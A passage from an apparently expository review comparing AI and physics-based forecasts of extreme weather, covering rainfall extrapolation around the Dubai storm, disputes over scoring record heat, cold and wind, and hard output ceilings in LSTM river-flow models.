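Retraining from scratch would be more convincing, and *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models on record breaking heat* (2026) also recommends it for finding out how far forecasts of extremes depend on similar events in training. The computing time required deterred Sun and colleagues. *Fixing the Double Penalty in Data-Driven Weather Forecasting* (Subich, Husain and colleagues, 2025) gives a rough idea of the amount. It reports fine-tuning a smaller version of GraphCast in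 26 days of graphics-processor time and estimates that full training of models that size takes about a year of processor time. Two full training runs would take about as much processor time as the 25 FourCastNet networks of the cyclone experiment, although the version of GraphCast used for Dubai is larger and would need more.

### Rarity and blur

Sun and colleagues next looked for extrapolation in heavier storms, picking the five wettest similar storms of 2020–2023. These fell outside GraphCast's training period and produced around 90 to 100 mm in 12 hours. None was a global gray swan, because the training data included totals of up to 126 mm, but GraphCast's five-day forecasts peaked at only 30 to 60 mm. For a storm over Florida in December 2023, the forecast was close to 60 mm, compared with 90 mm in ERA5. Sun and colleagues argue that a model that performs poorly on intensities inside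 its training range is unlikely to have reached Dubai's total by extrapolation.

The argument is indirect, because none of the five storms required extrapolation. Selecting the storms that turned out wettest also makes forecasts look too dry, since nobody can tell five days ahead which storm will be worst. Translocation does not explain why GraphCast predicted more than 80% of the Dubai peak but only about one to two thirds of the peaks in the five storms.

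Two problems could produce such shortfalls. The first is data imbalance. Extremes are so rare that they contribute little to the average error that training reduces, so the network fits ordinary weather at their expense. If an event has no precedent, the training data contains no examples of it at all. The second is spectral bias, the tendency of neural networks to learn broad, smooth patterns more readily than fine detail. Heavy rain is concentrated in small areas, so a blurred forecast loses its peak even when the storm is in the right place.

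FuXi forecast 44 mm of rain for Dubai one day ahead, well above the previous maximum, but about 25 mm five days ahead. The storm was equally rare in the training data at both lead times, so rarity cannot explain the difference. The team also measured how much variation the forecasts contained at each spatial scale. Both FuXi and GraphCast had too little fine detail after one day. By day ten, GraphCast had lost only slightly more, whereas FuXi lacked variation even at large scales. FuXi's low five-day forecast is therefore poor evidence that it cannot forecast unprecedented rain.

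Sun and colleagues classify spectral bias as an optimisation error, a failure of training to find the best network. But blur can also be what the squared error rewards, as with the storm equally likely to reach 960 or 985 hPa, and Subich and colleagues work out how much of it gives the lowest error. Take a quantity with a standard deviation of 1, and a forecast of it with standard deviation σ and correlation ρ with the outcome. The expected squared error is

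$$\sigma^2+1-2\sigma\rho,$$

which is smallest when σ = ρ. If the correlation at five days is 0.6, the forecast with the lowest error shows only 60% of the real variation. Fine details become unpredictable first, so they fade first.

Subich and colleagues reduced the blur by changing the error measure. They split the squared error at each scale into a part for the wrong amplitude and a part for the wrong position, then altered the second so that a network no longer lowers its error by weakening a feature whose position it cannot predict. After fine-tuning on this measure, GraphCast could resolve features of about 160 km instead of 1,250 km, and it forecast cyclone strength and strong surface winds better. Much of the blur thus seems to be something that can be removed without adding new storms to the data. The Dubai study therefore cannot rule out extrapolation, because blur may have hidden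 it, as Sun and colleagues acknowledge.

The rainfall generator tested without Hurricane Harvey provides some evidence on the other side. *Generated storm lifecycles fill the rare-event tail of short rainfall records* reports that for a typical withheld storm, 34% of the generated versions came within a factor of 1.25 of both its duration and its peak intensity. The generator was trained only on southeast Texas, so it could not have learned from distant storms. But its task was easier than forecasting, because it was given the storm's opening rainfall and told to produce something extreme. The withheld storms were also extreme in their combination of duration and intensity, but not necessarily in either one alone.

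### How much one storm can show

The evidence that AI models translocate rainfall comes almost entirely from Dubai, and other cases are mixed. Messori and colleagues describe the July 2021 rain in Henan, China, which broke the national hourly record. GraphCast captured the large-scale weather pattern and was better than the European Centre's physics-based model at predicting how the rain developed over time and where it fell. But it underestimated the total, even in forecasts that started as the rain began, and there the physics-based model did better. Messori and colleagues also cite a model related to FuXi that forecast Eurasian cold spells three to four weeks ahead but did less well on an atypical weather pattern with few similar examples in training. This is consistent with the idea that these models need similar past events, but it does not show that those events can come from another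 region.

Dubai may also have been an easy case. According to Magnusson and colleagues, the average of the European Centre's physics-based ensemble pointed to extreme rain ten days ahead, one to two days before AIFS did. From about a week ahead, the average stayed at 70 to 80 mm in 24 hours. The same model's forecasts for that time of year in past years had never exceeded 25 mm. Magnusson and colleagues attribute this "extraordinary predictability" to the large-scale weather system that drove the storm. But the local amount remained very uncertain, and even on the last day the ensemble's members ranged from 20 to almost 200 mm.

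ERA5's rainfall is also imperfect, because it comes largely from the physics-based model behind the reanalysis, on a coarse grid and without direct correction from rain measurements. Magnusson and colleagues made a similar estimate from the European Centre's short forecasts. It gave Dubai 48 mm in 24 hours, a third of what fell at the airport, and more than 160 mm further south. Such errors matter little for a study of generalisation, because the models were trained on ERA5's rainfall and tested on the same kind of data. They matter more for warnings, since a model could reproduce such an estimate exactly and still badly understate the flood.

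### Deciding in advance what counts as similar

Translocation can help forecasters decide whether to trust a model only if they can tell beforehand whether a coming storm resembles storms elsewhere that were just as extreme. In the Dubai study, experts chose the criteria for comparable storms after the event, and the 60 mm threshold is Dubai's own rainfall total. The criteria do not include moisture transport, although that was the storm's most unusual feature.

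Engineers who design dams have faced the same problem for a century. They supplement short local records with storm transposition, which estimates what an observed storm would have done at a different site. The National Academies' *Modernizing Probable Maximum Precipitation Estimation* (2024) calls the current approach subjective, because experts decide storm by storm how far each may move. For example, early planners of flood defences for Ohio's Miami River left out a huge storm of July 1916 in North Carolina because they believed such storms could not cross the mountains. The type of storm can also be unclear. The remnants of Hurricane Ida in 2021 could be classed as tropical, extratropical or local, and the choice changes the estimated maximum rainfall at other sites. Hendricks Dietrich, Lawler and colleagues likewise treat deciding which regions are similar enough to exchange storms as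 an open problem in *Challenges in Identifying Hydrometeorologically Homogenous Regions for use in Hydrologic Modeling* (2024).

Researchers could still do some of this work before a storm arrives. They could fix the storm type, season and relevant combination of variables, then count the storms in the training data that equal a forecast storm. They might also compare the network's internal representations of storms. Sun and colleagues speculate that GraphCast may represent similar storms from distant regions in nearly the same way, in which case translocation would amount to interpolation between familiar cases. If so, forecasters could measure how far a new storm's representation lies from those cases and treat a large distance as a warning sign.

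Either rule would need to be tested on many local records, to see whether forecasts succeed only when the rule identifies an equally extreme event elsewhere. Such an event is probably not enough to ensure a good forecast. In the worldwide comparison by Zhang and colleagues, AI models underestimated local records of heat, cold and wind, and some of those records presumably had equals elsewhere.

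## Record heat, cold and wind worldwide, and the dispute over scoring

Twenty cyclones and one rainstorm are a small sample, but somewhere in the world a place breaks a local weather record almost every day. In *Physics-based models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes* (*Science Advances*, April 2026), Zhang, Fischer and colleagues collected about 249,000 such records from a single year and found that a physics-based model forecast them better than three leading AI models did. By October, three other teams had challenged the study's scoring method.

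### A benchmark of local records

Zhang and colleagues defined records using ERA5 data for 1979–2017, the training period of most of the AI models they tested. For each of 244,450 land grid cells outside Antarctica, and for each calendar month, they found the highest and lowest temperature two metres above the ground and the strongest wind at ten metres. Any later value beyond these limits counted as a record. They checked every cell at midnight and noon Universal Time throughout 2020 and found 162,751 heat records, 32,991 cold records and 53,345 wind records. They left out rainfall because ERA5's estimates of it have large regional biases.

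Even the heat records made up only about one in 1,100 of the year's cases. They are also far from independent, because one heatwave can break records in many neighbouring cells for days. The limits stay fixed after 2017, so a cell can break the same record repeatedly.

The three AI models were GraphCast, FuXi and Huawei's Pangu-Weather, all deterministic. The physics-based model was HRES, the European Centre's single high-resolution forecast. Zhang and colleagues measured accuracy by root mean square error (RMSE), the square root of the average squared error.

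Over all cases in 2020, GraphCast and FuXi forecast temperature better than HRES at most lead times, and all three AI models forecast wind better. But in record-breaking cases, HRES had smaller errors for heat, cold and wind at almost every lead time, and its advantage was greatest in forecasts a few days ahead. The AI models predicted too few records, and the extremes they did predict were too mild.

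In two-day forecasts, the AI models' errors grew almost linearly with the margin by which the old record was broken, as if each forecast had a soft cap at some local value. HRES's error for cold records barely changed with the margin, and it underestimated heat and wind records only slightly. Zhang and colleagues conclude that the AI models have a structural problem with extrapolation. The FourCastNet version trained without strong cyclones showed a similar pattern, as its forecast storms stopped strengthening near the maximum intensity in its training data.

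### Checks against selection effects

Choosing cases by their outcome can distort a comparison, so Zhang and colleagues checked for this in several ways. The ranking was the same in 2018, in every season and in most climate zones. It also did not change when they kept only the largest exceedance per month in each cell.

Zhang and colleagues also compared precision, the share of forecast records that occur, with recall, the share of actual records that a model forecasts. A model can raise its recall by forecasting more extreme values everywhere, but this also causes more false alarms. They therefore shifted all forecasts up or down by as much as 1.5 standard deviations and traced how precision and recall changed together. At the same recall, HRES had higher precision than GraphCast for all three kinds of record. This is stronger evidence than the errors on records alone, because it counts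 false alarms and because the shifts can offset a model's tendency to forecast values that are too mild.

Another check selected cases by forecast rather than outcome, using only those in which both HRES and GraphCast predicted a record. HRES again had smaller errors, though on a much smaller sample.

HRES starts from the European Centre's operational analysis, its best real-time estimate of the current weather, which differs somewhat from ERA5. In the main comparison, Zhang and colleagues measured the AI models against ERA5 and HRES against the operational analysis. As a last check, they measured every model against the operational analysis, using versions of GraphCast and Pangu-Weather meant for operational data. HRES still did better.

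The novelty of the records cannot fully explain the errors of GraphCast's operational version in this check. Its developers had fine-tuned it on analyses from 2016–2021, which include both test years, so it had already trained on the records it underestimated. Smoothing is probably part of the cause.

### The forecaster's dilemma

All three AI models were trained to minimise squared error or a similar measure, which favours forecasts close to the average of the possible outcomes. The main objection to the benchmark is that even an ideal forecast of this average looks as if it underestimates the extremes when it is scored only on cases that turned out extreme.

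Suppose the temperature's departure from normal is the sum of a part known in advance and independent noise, each with variance 1. Nobody can predict the noise, so the ideal forecast is the known part. Averaged over all days, this forecast is neither too high nor too low. The departure has variance 2, so its standard deviation is about 1.41.

On days when the outcome is more than 2 standard deviations above normal, it averages 3.36. The known part and the noise have the same variance, so each contributes half of this on average. The forecast therefore averages 1.68, about 1.7 too low. On days above 3 standard deviations, the outcome averages 4.64 and the forecast is 2.3 too low. The shortfall grows linearly with the outcome, although nothing in the example caps the forecast.

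Van Velthoven, Decancq and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the record*, prove that for any given state of knowledge, the ideal average forecast is too low on cases selected for exceeding a threshold, and that raising the threshold never reduces the shortfall. Real error curves pool many places and dates, so they need not follow this pattern exactly.

*Forecaster's Dilemma* (Lerch, Thorarinsdottir and colleagues, 2015) named the problem and showed how badly scoring forecasts only on extreme outcomes can mislead. The paper simulated an outcome with a variance of 1, a third of it predictable, and compared a perfect forecaster with an "extremist" who added 2.5 to every perfect forecast. Over all cases, the average squared error was 0.67 for the perfect forecaster and 6.96 for the extremist. On the highest 5% of outcomes, the extremist did better, with an error of 1.61 against 2.12.

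The public often selects cases this way. Lerch and colleagues mention the Italian scientists who were convicted of manslaughter in 2012 for failing to warn of the L'Aquila earthquake and later acquitted on appeal. *Preventing the Forecaster's Evaluation Dilemma* (2023) gives the everyday example of a shop that evaluates its sales forecast only when the strawberries have run out by midday.

The dilemma weakens the argument that growing errors show a cap, but it probably does not explain all of the benchmark's results. How far an ideal forecast falls short depends on how much of the outcome is noise. If noise supplies a tenth of the variance instead of half, the ideal forecast falls short by only a tenth of the outcome. Forecasts a few days ahead contain relatively little noise, yet HRES had its largest advantage at that range.

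Selection alone also does not give a physics-based run a lower error than the ideal average. Suppose the run equals the known part plus its own independent noise, again with variance 1. On days above 2 standard deviations, it is also 1.7 too low on average, and its RMSE is 2.1, compared with 1.8 for the ideal average. HRES won on records, so either it had better information, a tendency to exaggerate or a closer match to the scoring data, or the AI models fell short of the ideal average.

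### Scores that count false alarms

A fair score has to include the days on which nothing happened. For a yes-or-no event such as a record, the usual choice is the Brier score, the squared difference between the forecast probability p and the outcome o, which is 1 if the event occurs and 0 if not:

$$\mathrm{BS}=(p-o)^2$$

A score is proper if, over all cases, a forecaster cannot expect to improve it by stating anything other than the true probabilities. If the true chance of a record is 10%, a forecaster who states 10% can expect a score of 0.09, where lower is better, while one who states 50% can expect 0.25. If only the days with a record counted, forecasting 100% every day would give the best score.

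The Brier score ignores how far a record is broken. The threshold-weighted continuous ranked probability score (threshold-weighted CRPS) takes this into account. It is the part of the ordinary CRPS that lies above a threshold t:

$$\mathrm{twCRPS}_t(F,y)=\int_t^{\infty}\left(F(z)-\mathbf{1}\{y\le z\}\right)^2dz$$

F(z) is the forecast probability that the temperature is at or below z. The term after the minus sign is 1 if the observed temperature y is at or below z, and 0 otherwise. The formula adds up the Brier scores for every threshold from t upwards.

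Van Velthoven and colleagues give the example of a place whose record is 40 °C and a forecast centred on 41 °C with a standard deviation of 1 °C, which gives a record an 84% chance. If the temperature reaches 43 °C, the Brier score is 0.03 and the threshold-weighted CRPS is 1.4 °C, because the forecast gave a record a high probability but was centred 2 °C too low. If it reaches only 38 °C, the scores are 0.71 and 0.6 °C. The threshold must come from past data so that the outcome doesn't affect which part of the forecast counts.

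### What a deterministic forecast still reveals

A deterministic forecast may still carry information about extremes. If a model's forecast of 36 °C is often followed by 40 °C, a forecaster who knows this can issue a warning at 36 °C. Biegert, Allen and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Fair Comparisons of AI- and Physics-Based Weather Models for Extreme Events*, measured this information for 2020. They converted each model's forecasts into probability distributions, assuming only that a higher forecast means a higher range of outcomes. To treat all models the same way, they used for every model the distributions that scored best on the test data under this assumption.

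With this adjustment, GraphCast scored better than HRES on monthly records for every variable, type of record and lead time. The ranking of the models hardly changed between ordinary weather and records. This suggests that much of the benchmark's reversal came from forecasts being systematically too mild, and less of it from models failing to detect the situations that lead to records.

The result describes potential skill, which the method could not achieve in real forecasts. Biegert and colleagues point out that the method's distributions contain only values already observed. If a weather service fitted them to the historical archive that defines the records, they would give every new record a probability of zero, whichever model supplied the forecast.

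Biegert and colleagues also summarise a follow-up on 2022, which Zhang co-wrote. It compared HRES with operational versions of Pangu-Weather, GraphCast and Aurora (an AI model from Microsoft), all started from the same data and scored against the same data. HRES scored better on observed records alone. It also had the best potential skill at short lead times, but was not consistently better at longer ones. Errors in the tail were mostly misses for the AI models and mostly false alarms for HRES. HRES's remaining advantage at short lead times suggests that its better scores there came at least partly from better information.

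### Record heat in 2022

For a weather service, it is more useful to know whether models that produce probabilities themselves can forecast records. One way to get probabilities with little computation is to run a deterministic model as an ensemble. Almeida, Fernández-Torres and colleagues (2026), in *On the Predictive Skill of Artificial Intelligence-based Weather Models for Extreme Events*, did this with GraphCast, FuXi and a third model, building 50-member ensembles. These narrowed but did not close the gap to the European Centre's physics-based ensemble and to an AI model trained to give probabilities.

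Wessel, Spuler and colleagues (2026), in *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models*, tested two AI models of that second kind, operational versions of GenCast and FGN (which Google calls WeatherNext 2), on heat over land in 2022. They counted a temperature as a record if it exceeded the 1979–2017 maximum for the same grid cell, month and hour of the day, so an unusually warm night could set one. They used the operational analysis as the reference and compared the AI models with the European Centre's ensemble, both raw and after a statistical correction fitted to its forecasts from 2018 and 2019.

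| | Brier score for records, compared with the raw ensemble | Records above every ensemble member | Observed records per forecast record |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physics-based ensemble, raw | – | 39–45% | 1.48 |
| Physics-based ensemble, corrected | 14% better | 9–16% | 0.72 |
| GenCast | 21% better | 11–21% | about 0.95 |
| WeatherNext 2 | 24% better | 9–17% | about 0.97 |

The Brier scores and the ratios in the last column are for forecasts three days ahead, while the missed records cover lead times from 12 hours to five days. For about four in ten records, no member of the raw physics-based ensemble was as hot as the outcome.

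The share of missed records is calculated only from records that occurred, so it is subject to the forecaster's dilemma. The corrected ensemble missed about as few records as the AI models, but partly because it forecast too many: only 72 occurred for every 100 it predicted. It did much worse than both AI models on the Brier score, which penalizes those false alarms.

Wessel and colleagues also tested tail calibration, which has two conditions. Events above the threshold t must happen as often as the forecasts imply, which is what the last column of the table measures. When such an event happens, its size must also fit the upper part of the forecast distribution,

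$$F_t(y)=\frac{F(y)-F(t)}{1-F(t)}.$$

If the forecasts are calibrated, the values of this expression for the observed events are spread evenly between 0 and 1. For both AI models, the largest gap between the actual spread and an even one was less than 0.02. Their stated chances of record heat were therefore roughly reliable, at least on average over the world's land in that year.

Measurements from 5,778 weather stations supported the ranking. For station records, WeatherNext 2 improved the Brier score over the physics-based ensemble by 10% three days ahead and 19% three and a half days ahead, while GenCast improved it by 7% and 16%. But an ensemble that is calibrated on a grid may not be calibrated at individual stations. Half of the station records lay above every member of the AI ensembles, and 62–63% lay above every member of the physics-based one.

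Wessel and colleagues attribute much of the result in *Science Advances* to an unequal comparison between HRES, a single physical simulation, and AI models that predict an average. In their data, HRES was above the average of the physics-based ensemble in more than 80% of record cases, which they explain by saying that a single run does not shrink towards the average. This explanation seems incomplete, because a run drawn at random from the ensemble's distribution would lie above its average only about half the time, even on days that later set a record. The ensemble also ran on a coarser grid than HRES in 2022, so it probably did not reproduce some local features that HRES shared with the operational analysis.

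### Cold, wind and deeper records

Van Velthoven and colleagues extended the test to cold and wind, again over land in 2022. They compared the European Centre's ensemble with WeatherNext 2, GenCast-mini (a lightweight version of GenCast), and two research models, ArchesWeatherGen and U-Cast. They took the records from ERA5 for 1979–2021, on a 1.5-degree grid (about 170 km). They also moved the thresholds beyond the records in steps. The depth k of a threshold is its distance beyond the record, divided by the year-to-year standard deviation of that month's extreme.

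Two days ahead, with ERA5 as the reference, all four AI models had a better threshold-weighted CRPS at the record, by 18–34% for heat and 34–41% for cold. For wind, three were 16–19% better and GenCast-mini was 29% worse. Ten days ahead, the gains shrank to 2–10% for heat and 9–17% for cold.

For heat, the AI models' advantage grew as cases went further beyond the old record, reaching 55–62% at k = 2. If the models had hit a cap near the old record, one might expect their advantage to shrink. But only 28 heat cases reached k = 2, compared with 5,129 at the record itself, and several of the 28 may belong to the same heatwave.

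Much of the gain also came from cases in which no record occurred. At the record threshold, these cases accounted for about 99% of WeatherNext 2's improvement on heat and 54–58% of the other models' improvement. Giving a low probability to records that don't occur is useful, because a weather service that avoids false alarms keeps the public's trust, but it is a different skill from forecasting a record.

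On the 28 deepest heat cases, WeatherNext 2's ordinary CRPS was 18% worse than that of the physics-based ensemble and GenCast-mini's was 20% worse, even though both had much better scores over all cases. But the physics-based ensemble had forecast such heat 8.3 times as often as it occurred, and scoring only observed extremes favors a model that forecasts them too often. The result therefore does not show that the physics-based ensemble was better at forecasting extreme heat.

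The evidence for cold is firmer. In the 203 cases at k = 2, WeatherNext 2's average penalty was 0.38 °C, against 0.74 °C for the physics-based ensemble. Its penalty for false alarms was only slightly larger than the ensemble's, so its overall score was 41.5% better. The results for wind are mixed. ArchesWeatherGen scored better than the physics-based ensemble at every depth and lead time, but WeatherNext 2 and U-Cast scored about 5% worse than the ensemble at k = 2 ten days ahead. WeatherNext 2 forecast wind that extreme 5.3 times as often as it occurred.

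### Why the physics-based ensemble looks biased both ways

Wessel and colleagues report that the physics-based ensemble forecasts too few heat records, while Van Velthoven and colleagues report that it forecasts far too many. Wessel and colleagues divide observed events by forecast events and get 1.48, whereas Van Velthoven and colleagues divide forecast events by observed events and get 8.31. If both ratios are written as forecast over observed events, they are 0.68 and 8.31, so the two teams still disagree on the direction of the bias.

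The different thresholds probably explain much of this. The 0.68 refers to the record itself and the 8.31 to a level two standard deviations beyond it. The rarer an event is, the more a small error in a model's average temperature changes how often the model predicts it. If temperatures follow a normal distribution and a model runs one standard deviation too warm, it will exceed a threshold at 2 standard deviations about seven times too often, and one at 4 about 43 times too often. An ensemble that runs slightly cool in most places and warm in a few could therefore predict too few records overall but too many that break the old record by a wide margin.

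The time of day matters too. The figure of 1.48 comes from forecasts for midnight Universal Time, when it is night over most of the world's land. Wessel and colleagues found the ensemble much better calibrated by day. Van Velthoven and colleagues used one record for both hours, and the warmer hour will usually set it.

The teams also used different reference data, grids and historical periods. The choice of reference data can change the ratio a lot at the record itself, where ERA5 has 5,129 heat cases on the coarse grid and the operational analysis has 3,514. It cannot explain the surplus at k = 2, because the operational analysis has even fewer cases there than ERA5, 21 instead of 28.

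### Rankings that depend on the reference

ERA5 and the operational analysis are both estimates of the weather, and they often differ on whether a record was broken. Wessel and colleagues counted 622,799 heat records in ERA5 for 2022 and 795,818 in the operational analysis, but only 317,268 were in both. Some of the mismatches are in mountainous areas, where the finer grid of the operational analysis captures differences in height that ERA5 smooths out.

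To see how much this matters for deterministic models, Van Velthoven and colleagues returned to 2020. They selected the records using one of two datasets, then measured the errors against either the same dataset or the other. The table gives the RMSE, in °C, of two-day-ahead forecasts of heat records.

| Records selected from | Errors measured against | HRES | GraphCast | Pangu-Weather | FuXi |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
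| ERA5 | ERA5 | 2.27 | 1.42 | 1.48 | 1.42 |
| ERA5 | Operational analysis | 0.87 | 1.40 | 1.42 | 1.49 |
| Operational analysis | ERA5 | 1.66 | 1.27 | 1.32 | 1.33 |
| Operational analysis | Operational analysis | 1.16 | 1.80 | 1.85 | 1.90 |

Every AI model beats HRES when scored against ERA5, but loses to it when the same forecasts are scored against the operational analysis. Each model does best against the data it started from. The same reversal appears in the cases where both HRES and an AI model forecast a heat record, so selecting cases by outcome does not cause it.

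The main comparison in *Science Advances* took its records from ERA5 and measured each model against its own data. The table shows the resulting errors, 0.87 for HRES and 1.42–1.48 for the AI models. This method favors HRES because records selected from ERA5 will include many cases in which ERA5 itself is too warm, and only the AI models are measured against those values. Zhang and colleagues noticed that the operational analysis was slightly milder in these cases and suggested selection bias as a reason. If each model's own data are used both to select the records and to measure the errors, the error for HRES rises to 1.16, while the AI models stay at 1.42–1.48. The gap is then about half as large, though the two sets of records are no longer the same.

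HRES's advantage is more robust on wind, where it had the smallest errors on observed records under all four combinations. It also predicted many more of those records. With ERA5 as the reference, HRES predicted 43% of wind records two days ahead and GraphCast 22%, but only 25% of the records HRES predicted occurred, compared with 62% of GraphCast's.

The scores of probabilistic models also depend on the reference dataset. When scored against ERA5, the two AI models tested by Wessel and colleagues lost most of their advantage on records, and at some hours the physics-based ensemble had the better Brier score. By contrast, a version of GenCast trained only on ERA5 beat the physics-based ensemble in 2020 when scored against ERA5, but lost to it when scored against the operational analysis. Station measurements are the best way to resolve this disagreement because none of the models learned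 directly from them, although both reference datasets incorporate station data. So far, the station results cover only heat in a single year.

### What remains in dispute

In their November 2026 review, Messori and colleagues still concluded that physics-based models do better on record-breaking events. Only a handful of the 73 studies they reviewed deal with records, and the *Science Advances* benchmark is the most comprehensive of these. They left out preprints, including both October studies, but mention that they know of contrasting unpublished results. They recommend giving all models the same starting data and using a reference independent of every model, a standard that the benchmark's main comparison does not meet.

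Neither AI nor physics-based models were consistently better across the review's individual cases. In December 2022 a cold front crossed the US High Plains and the temperature fell by more than 34 °C in 12 hours. AI models predicted the front's timing and position better three to four days ahead, while operational physics-based models moved it too slowly. But the AI models did not reproduce the sharp temperature contrast that made the front exceptional.

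For heat and cold, the newer evidence supports trusting a good probabilistic AI model at least as much as the physics-based ensemble, if the user checks it against local measurements. The concern that AI models underestimate extremes still holds for wind, and for deterministic AI models in general. The choice can also depend on how much protection costs compared with the loss it would prevent. In an economic comparison described by Messori and colleagues, HRES was worth more where protection is relatively cheap, because it catches more extremes, while the European Centre's AI model AIFS was worth more where protection is expensive, because it raises fewer false alarms.

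None of these results settles whether AI models can extrapolate. Zhang and colleagues count every local record as out of distribution, but the models train on data from the whole globe and every season. A record for March may be an ordinary temperature for May in the same cell, or for March a few hundred kilometres to the south, so a model might forecast it by translocation, as GraphCast seems to have done for Dubai's rain. None of the four studies separates records that were matched elsewhere in the training data from those that were not. Wessel and colleagues accept that their results do not rule out a failure to extrapolate.

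Most local records are new only for one place and month, so a test limited to records unmatched in any other place or month would probably have very few cases.

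## River-flow networks with a maximum output

The neural network that hydrologists use most often to predict river flow has a hard limit on its output, which anyone with the trained network can calculate before a flood occurs. The soft cap that AI weather models seemed to have when forecasting records was only a pattern in their errors and may not be a real limit.

This network is called a long short-term memory network, or LSTM. Its inputs are a year of daily weather, such as rainfall and temperature, and fixed facts about the catchment (the area that drains into the river), such as its slope and soil. Its output is the river's flow on the last day of that year. Hydrologists often divide the flow by the catchment's area to express it in millimetres a day, which they can compare directly with rainfall.

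### How an LSTM turns rain into flow

A downpour that would soak into dry ground can cause a flood after a wet month, so the network needs a memory. An LSTM's memory is a list of numbers called cell states. Each day, the network updates every cell state c and computes a hidden value h from it:

$$c_t=f_t\,c_{t-1}+i_t\,g_t,\qquad h_t=o_t\tanh(c_t)$$

The new information, g, lies between −1 and 1 and depends on the day's weather and the previous day's hidden values. The other three quantities are gates, with values between 0 and 1. The forget gate f sets how much of the old memory remains, the input gate i sets how much new information enters, and the output gate o sets how much of the memory appears in the hidden value. The function tanh maps any number to a value between −1 and 1.

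A linear output layer then multiplies each hidden value by a weight w, adds up the results and adds a constant b, called the bias:

$$y_t=b+\sum_{k=1}^{n}w_k\,h_{k,t}$$

### The ceiling

Kratzert, Gauch and colleagues (2024), in *Never train a Long Short-Term Memory (LSTM) network on a single basin*, derive the cap from these equations. Every hidden value lies between −1 and 1, so no term in the sum can exceed the absolute value of its weight. The output therefore cannot exceed

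$$b+\sum_{k=1}^{n}|w_k|.$$

Training fixes the bias and the weights, and after that no amount of rain can raise this limit.

Suppose a network has three hidden values, with weights 2, −1 and 0.5, and a bias of 0.2. Its output approaches a maximum of 2 + 1 + 0.5 + 0.2 = 3.7 as the first and third hidden values approach 1 and the second approaches −1. Networks usually train on standardised flows, so this figure must be converted back. If the average flow is 2 mm a day and the standard deviation is 5 mm a day, the maximum is 2 + 3.7 × 5 = 20.5 mm a day.

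The network may never get close to its maximum output. If heavy rain pushes all three hidden values towards 1, the output approaches only 2 − 1 + 0.5 + 0.2 = 1.7, or 10.5 mm a day.

Training on many rivers raises a network's maximum output, because the weights have to grow to fit the floods of the wettest catchments. Kratzert and colleagues trained some networks on 531 US catchments together and others on each catchment separately. In a ten-year test period, only 10 daily flows exceeded the joint network's maximum, whereas more than 6,000 exceeded the maximums of the separate networks. Yet 122 of the 150 recent LSTM studies they surveyed had trained on individual catchments.

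### Extreme rain in Switzerland

A network's output ceiling can be lower than floods in its training data. Baste, Klotz and colleagues (2025), in *Unveiling the limits of deep learning models in hydrological extrapolation tasks*, trained five LSTMs on ten years of data from 196 Swiss catchments. The ceiling averaged 73 mm a day, but 66 daily flows in the training data, about 0.01% of the total, were higher. The largest was 183 mm, during a flood in August 2005. Baste and colleagues consider the rarity of such flows a likely reason for the low ceiling, but could not separate its effect from that of other possible causes, such as noisy measurements.

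They then tested the networks with rain more extreme than the record. For 25 catchments with a weather station in or near them, they took official estimates of rainfall with return periods of 50, 100 and 300 years. They replaced the observed rain on 201 of the wettest days in the test period with these amounts. The highest output was 60 mm, on a day with 304 mm of rain. Even 1,000 mm a day for several days did not raise the output above 60 mm.

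Baste and colleagues compared the LSTM with a conceptual model called HBV, which represents a catchment as a few connected stores of water, such as snow, soil moisture and groundwater. They also tested a hybrid model, in which an LSTM sets the parameters of 16 HBV models. The hybrid averages their flows, then applies a delay for travel downstream to produce the forecast. HBV conserves water, so rain that does not evaporate must stay in a store or leave as river flow. Neither HBV nor the hybrid has a maximum output.

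In the three catchments that responded most strongly, the one-day rainfall with a 300-year return period was on average 39% higher than the 50-year amount. The LSTM's predicted peak flow rose by only 6%, and the hybrid's by 51%. In the LSTM's predictions, a smaller share of the rain therefore reaches the river as storms get heavier. Hydrologists generally expect this share to stay the same or grow, because more of the ground becomes saturated. The hybrid's response is close to a straight line because each of HBV's stores releases a fixed fraction of its contents per day.

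These storms never happened, so the models' predictions can't be checked against measured flows. The rainfall estimates are also for a single point, whereas the models were trained on averages over whole catchments. The LSTM was slightly more accurate than the hybrid when given the rain that actually fell on the 201 dates, with a root mean square error of 1.08 mm a day against 1.22. The experiment therefore shows that a model can perform very well on the available record and still respond implausibly to extreme rain.

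### Why the output stops short of the ceiling

The LSTM stopped at 60 mm, well short of 73 mm, partly because a single day of rain can add less than 1 to a cell state. In the update equation, the product of i and g always lies between −1 and 1. A cell that starts at zero can therefore reach a hidden value of at most tanh(1), or 0.76, after one day and tanh(3), or 0.995, after three. Baste and colleagues found more cells near their limits in three-day storms than in one-day storms. In most one-day storms, the input gate also kept much of the extreme rain out of the memory, or the forget gate discarded most of what the memory held.

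Larger networks and more varied data helped, but only up to a point. The table gives flows in millimetres a day.

| Cell states | Training data | Ceiling | Largest output with extreme rain | Largest flow in training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 64 | Switzerland | 73 | 60 | 183 |
| 256 | Switzerland | 120 | 76 | 183 |
| 64 | Switzerland and US | 115 | 84 | 299 |
| 256 | Switzerland and US | 193 | 110 | 299 |

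Baste and colleagues also gave extra weight to the largest error in training. This raised the ceiling above 100 mm, but the largest output rose only from 60 to 63 mm and overall accuracy fell. A newer type of LSTM, with exponential functions in place of the usual input and forget gates, had a lower ceiling than the original. When they replaced the tanh in the hidden value with a function with no upper limit, training became unstable.

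An ensemble of LSTMs does not give a reliable warning either. *Ranked Right, Sized Wrong* (2026) reports that when ensemble members differ only in their random starting weights, their spread understates the error in river flow, most of all at extreme flows. The spread does help show which forecasts are likely to be worse. But if every member has a similar maximum output, the members can agree closely on a flow that is far too low, much as the FourCastNet ensembles agreed that Hurricane Lee would weaken.

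### Why earlier tests were more favourable

An earlier test had suggested that LSTMs cope well with unseen floods. Frame, Kratzert and colleagues (2022), in *Deep learning rainfall–runoff predictions of extreme events*, trained an LSTM on 498 US catchments, using only years in which the highest flow had a return period of five years or less. They tested it on years with larger floods. In every class of flood, the LSTM predicted the peaks better than a conceptual model with the same restriction. It also beat the US National Water Model, a process-based system, except on floods with return periods of 25 to 100 years, where it was slightly worse. The National Water Model had an advantage because its developers had not withheld extreme floods when calibrating it.

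Acuña Espinoza, Loritz and colleagues (2025), in *Analyzing the generalization capabilities of a hybrid hydrological model*, repeated the test with a similar split and added a hybrid model. The LSTM, the hybrid and HBV performed about equally well on the rarest floods. The LSTM could output at most 83.9 mm a day, and its largest prediction was 78.9 mm, although a few observed floods exceeded 200 mm.

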